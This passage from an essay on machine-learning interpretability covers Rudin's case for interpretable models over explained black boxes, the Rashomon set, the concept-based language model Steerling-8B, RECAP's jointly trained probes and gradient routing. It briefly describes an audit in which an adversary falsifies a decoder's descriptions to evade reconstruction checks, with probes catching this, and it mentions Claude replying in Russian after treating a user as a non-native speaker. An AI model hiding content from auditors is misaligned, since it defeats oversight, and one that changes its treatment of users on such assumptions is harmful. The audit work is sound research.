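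Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can be wrong about which features the model uses. US courts use a commercial system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it.

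Her alternative comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules $f$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, 73% of the forms contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$).

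COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, because it is secret rather than complicated, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. She claims more broadly that simple models usually perform as well as complex ones when the data is a table of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

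For photographs, her group adds a layer to a neural network. The layer compares parts of the image with parts of training images, such as a sparrow's head, and the network predicts the class from the weighted similarities. The modified networks are roughly as accurate as the originals. The similarities determine the prediction, but ordinary network layers still compute them, so a user cannot see why two heads count as similar.

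### Equally accurate models that work differently

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields because of the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. If this set contains many different models, at least one of them is probably simple.

The same variety causes trouble for anyone who picks a model for its accuracy and then explains it. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, one training run might produce a model that outputs $x_1$ and another a model that outputs $x_2$. Their predictions would match, but marginal SHAP would give all the credit to $x_1$ in the first model and to $x_2$ in the second. Each explanation would be faithful to its model, but which one a loan applicant receives would depend on chance.

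Models that perform equally well often have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types that make identical predictions, and reports that they attribute importance to different features in more than a third of cases. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite a study in which the same feature had a positive attribution in one model and a negative attribution in another, although the models were almost equally accurate. They also cite a study in which changes that would reverse one model's decision did not reverse the decision of an equally good model.

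An explanation of a model can be accurate even if the choice of that model was arbitrary. An applicant who wants to know why the bank's model rejected them needs an explanation of that model. But they may also want to know whether an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, and no explanation of the bank's model can show this. The choice of model also matters to anyone who plans to act on the explanation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that models that fit the recorded outcomes equally well can support different interventions.

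*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) tests averaging several models as a partial remedy. In the example, averaging the two models would split the credit equally between the features. The explanation then varies less from one training run to the next, but it applies to the average of the models, so the bank would have to use that average for its decisions too.

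### A language model built around named concepts

A language model is too complex to write as a few rules. In Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead make one part of the model readable and send every prediction through it.

They argue that post-hoc methods lack a guarantee because ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text. It does not reward the model for keeping concepts in separate directions or for responding sensibly when part of the input is missing. A probe or an attribution method may still succeed, but only if the model happens to have the structure that the method assumes. Madsen and colleagues therefore require that an attribution predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it:

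$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \leq \xi$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the model's score for the output token $y$, $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change the intervention causes, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the change the attribution implies, and $\xi$ is the allowed error. They also require the model's training to include the kind of altered state the intervention produces.

Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling learns to fill in masked tokens. It therefore learns to treat a mask as missing information, which makes the mask a natural baseline for Integrated Gradients and avoids the problem of a baseline that never appeared in training. The points between the baseline and the input still don't appear in training, because they blend the mask's vector with a word's vector.

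To explain outputs by concepts, a module after the last transformer layer splits the activation into three parts, and the output score splits in the same way:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

$W_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$. The vector $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, drawn from a library of about 33,700. $\hat u$ is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token. Because the last step is linear, removing a concept from the sum changes the output score by exactly that concept's contribution, so $\xi = 0$ for this intervention.

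The guarantee covers only this last step. It does not explain how the transformer layers below compute the strength of each concept, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable. It also does not ensure that the concepts' names are right. In their example, a "sports" concept also carries hidden information about gender, so its contribution would be computed correctly but a reader would misunderstand what had contributed. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

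Concepts account for 0.876 of the output scores, or 0.893 after instruction tuning, but these figures include unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contribute 2 to a score, unnamed concepts 5 and the remainder 1, the share from concepts is $7/8 = 0.875$, although named concepts contribute only a quarter of the score.

### What the concept module costs

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, while six open models of similar size average between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison does not isolate how much the concept module lowers performance. To measure that, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module. They conclude that it slightly shifts how performance improves with computation, and that the penalty does not grow with scale. The penalty is hard to measure precisely across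 model sizes, because the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling.

Removing $\varepsilon$ would have made every output score a sum of concept contributions, but in a small-scale test it reduced the model's capability enough that the researchers kept $\varepsilon$.

The model's concept directions also did not make it easy to steer. After the main training, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added each concept's direction to earlier layers. That training had not included such additions. Training the model to respond to them raised its combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, but requesting the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before this extra training.

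Madsen and colleagues present the fixed library as an answer to the Rashomon problem, because every training run uses the same concepts and baseline. Explanations of different runs can therefore be compared, but they may still disagree, since two runs could produce the same output from different concepts.

### Keeping chosen content decodable

Dingeto, whose claim-flipping audit found that reconstruction barely depends on most specific claims, proposes a smaller change to training called RECAP. Linear heads, which work like probes, read the activations at one layer and predict chosen facts about the text. Unlike ordinary probes, they train together with the model:

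$$\min_{\theta, \phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\, \mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta), y\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text with the model's parameters $\theta$. The second is the error of the heads, with parameters $\phi$, when they predict the facts $y$ from the activation $h$. The weight $w$ sets how much that error matters. Training adjusts both $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce the error, so the model learns to keep the chosen facts where a linear probe can find them. Dingeto then discards the heads and tests the model with new probes, because the model and the heads may have adapted to each other.

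On the artificial stories, new probes recovered all the chosen content, and the prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New text decoders decoded that content correctly nearly 100% of the time, and the private codes disappeared.

The second test continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, to keep 64 chosen words decodable. The heads had to predict which of those words had occurred in the recent text. With well-designed targets, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, meaning the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase could be zero. New probes ranked a case where a word was present above one where it was absent 97 to 99% of the time, compared with 77 to 80% for the control model. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

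A new text decoder did much worse than the probes. Only 44 to 46% of the words in its descriptions had occurred in the text, although the figure for the control was just 6%. The descriptions included only 29% of the words that were present. A probe set to find the same share of words was right about 80% of the time, so most of the errors came from the decoder and not from missing information. Dingeto concludes that an auditor should use probes to check the decoder's descriptions. In a further test, an adversary replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. A probe still ranked a false word as more suspicious than a true one 95% of the time on the RECAP model, but only 51% of the time on the control.

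The method can fail even when the training loss is low. In a first attempt with 512 words, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes could decode nothing better than before. Giving rare words more weight fixed this. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning unless the heads remain part of the training.

### Assigning parts of a network in advance

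RECAP determines what an activation contains but not where. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control the location by choosing which parts of the network learn from which examples. For each example, they replace an activation $h$ during training with

$$m \odot h + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{sg}(h)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the coordinates that should learn from the example and 0 for the rest. The function $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The mask therefore doesn't change the network's output, but the error changes only the weights that feed the selected coordinates.

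They used this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They trained the first 16 numbers on the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 on the digits 5 to 9, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on the second 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same blur every time. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only five of the digits can also reconstruct the other five fairly well, so this result is not trivial.

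Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, this one gives a reason to expect a given coordinate in a latent traversal to concern particular digits. The half a coordinate belongs to is no longer arbitrary, although the 16 coordinates within each half still are. However, the researchers had to supply the digit labels, so the method built in a distinction they already knew rather than discovering one.

The assigned meaning can also spread to related concepts. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let the token "California" train only the first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, "California" had the output weights most closely aligned with that coordinate, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although nobody had assigned them to it. This spread helps researchers remove a capability, because related knowledge collects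 in the part they will delete, even if they labelled only some of the examples. But it makes the coordinate harder to explain, because a user who reads it as "California" will sometimes be wrong.

### The case for explaining finished models

Most models that people want explained already exist, and these methods cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained. Dingeto accepts this limit for RECAP. If a company trained a new version with readable parts, the explanations would describe only the new version. Because of the Rashomon problem, there is little reason to expect the old version to work the same way.

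Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, defend counterfactuals as an easy first step that helps people without placing heavy demands on businesses. Rudin replies that counterfactuals ignore circumstances not recorded in the database. She proposes that organizations should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well, or that they should at least have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Under the second rule, companies could still choose a black box, but their reports would show whether it was more accurate.

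Readable parts may also not be involved in the computation that matters. RECAP ensures that an activation stores the chosen facts, but when Dingeto changed the activation at that layer, the model's behaviour barely changed. Steerling's concepts determine its output scores, but the reasoning that an auditor cares about may take place in the layers before them. Finding out whether it does requires the same interventions as for any other network.

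The designers also have to decide before training what should be readable. That is reasonable for a credit model with twenty inputs, but much harder for a language model whose faults nobody has anticipated. A designer would probably not have thought to reserve a concept for treating a user as a non-native English speaker, the pattern behind Claude's Russian replies. Dingeto's probes did no better with words outside the chosen set on the RECAP model than on the control. Steerling leaves room for unforeseen concepts by learning some without labels, but researchers have to interpret those after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.
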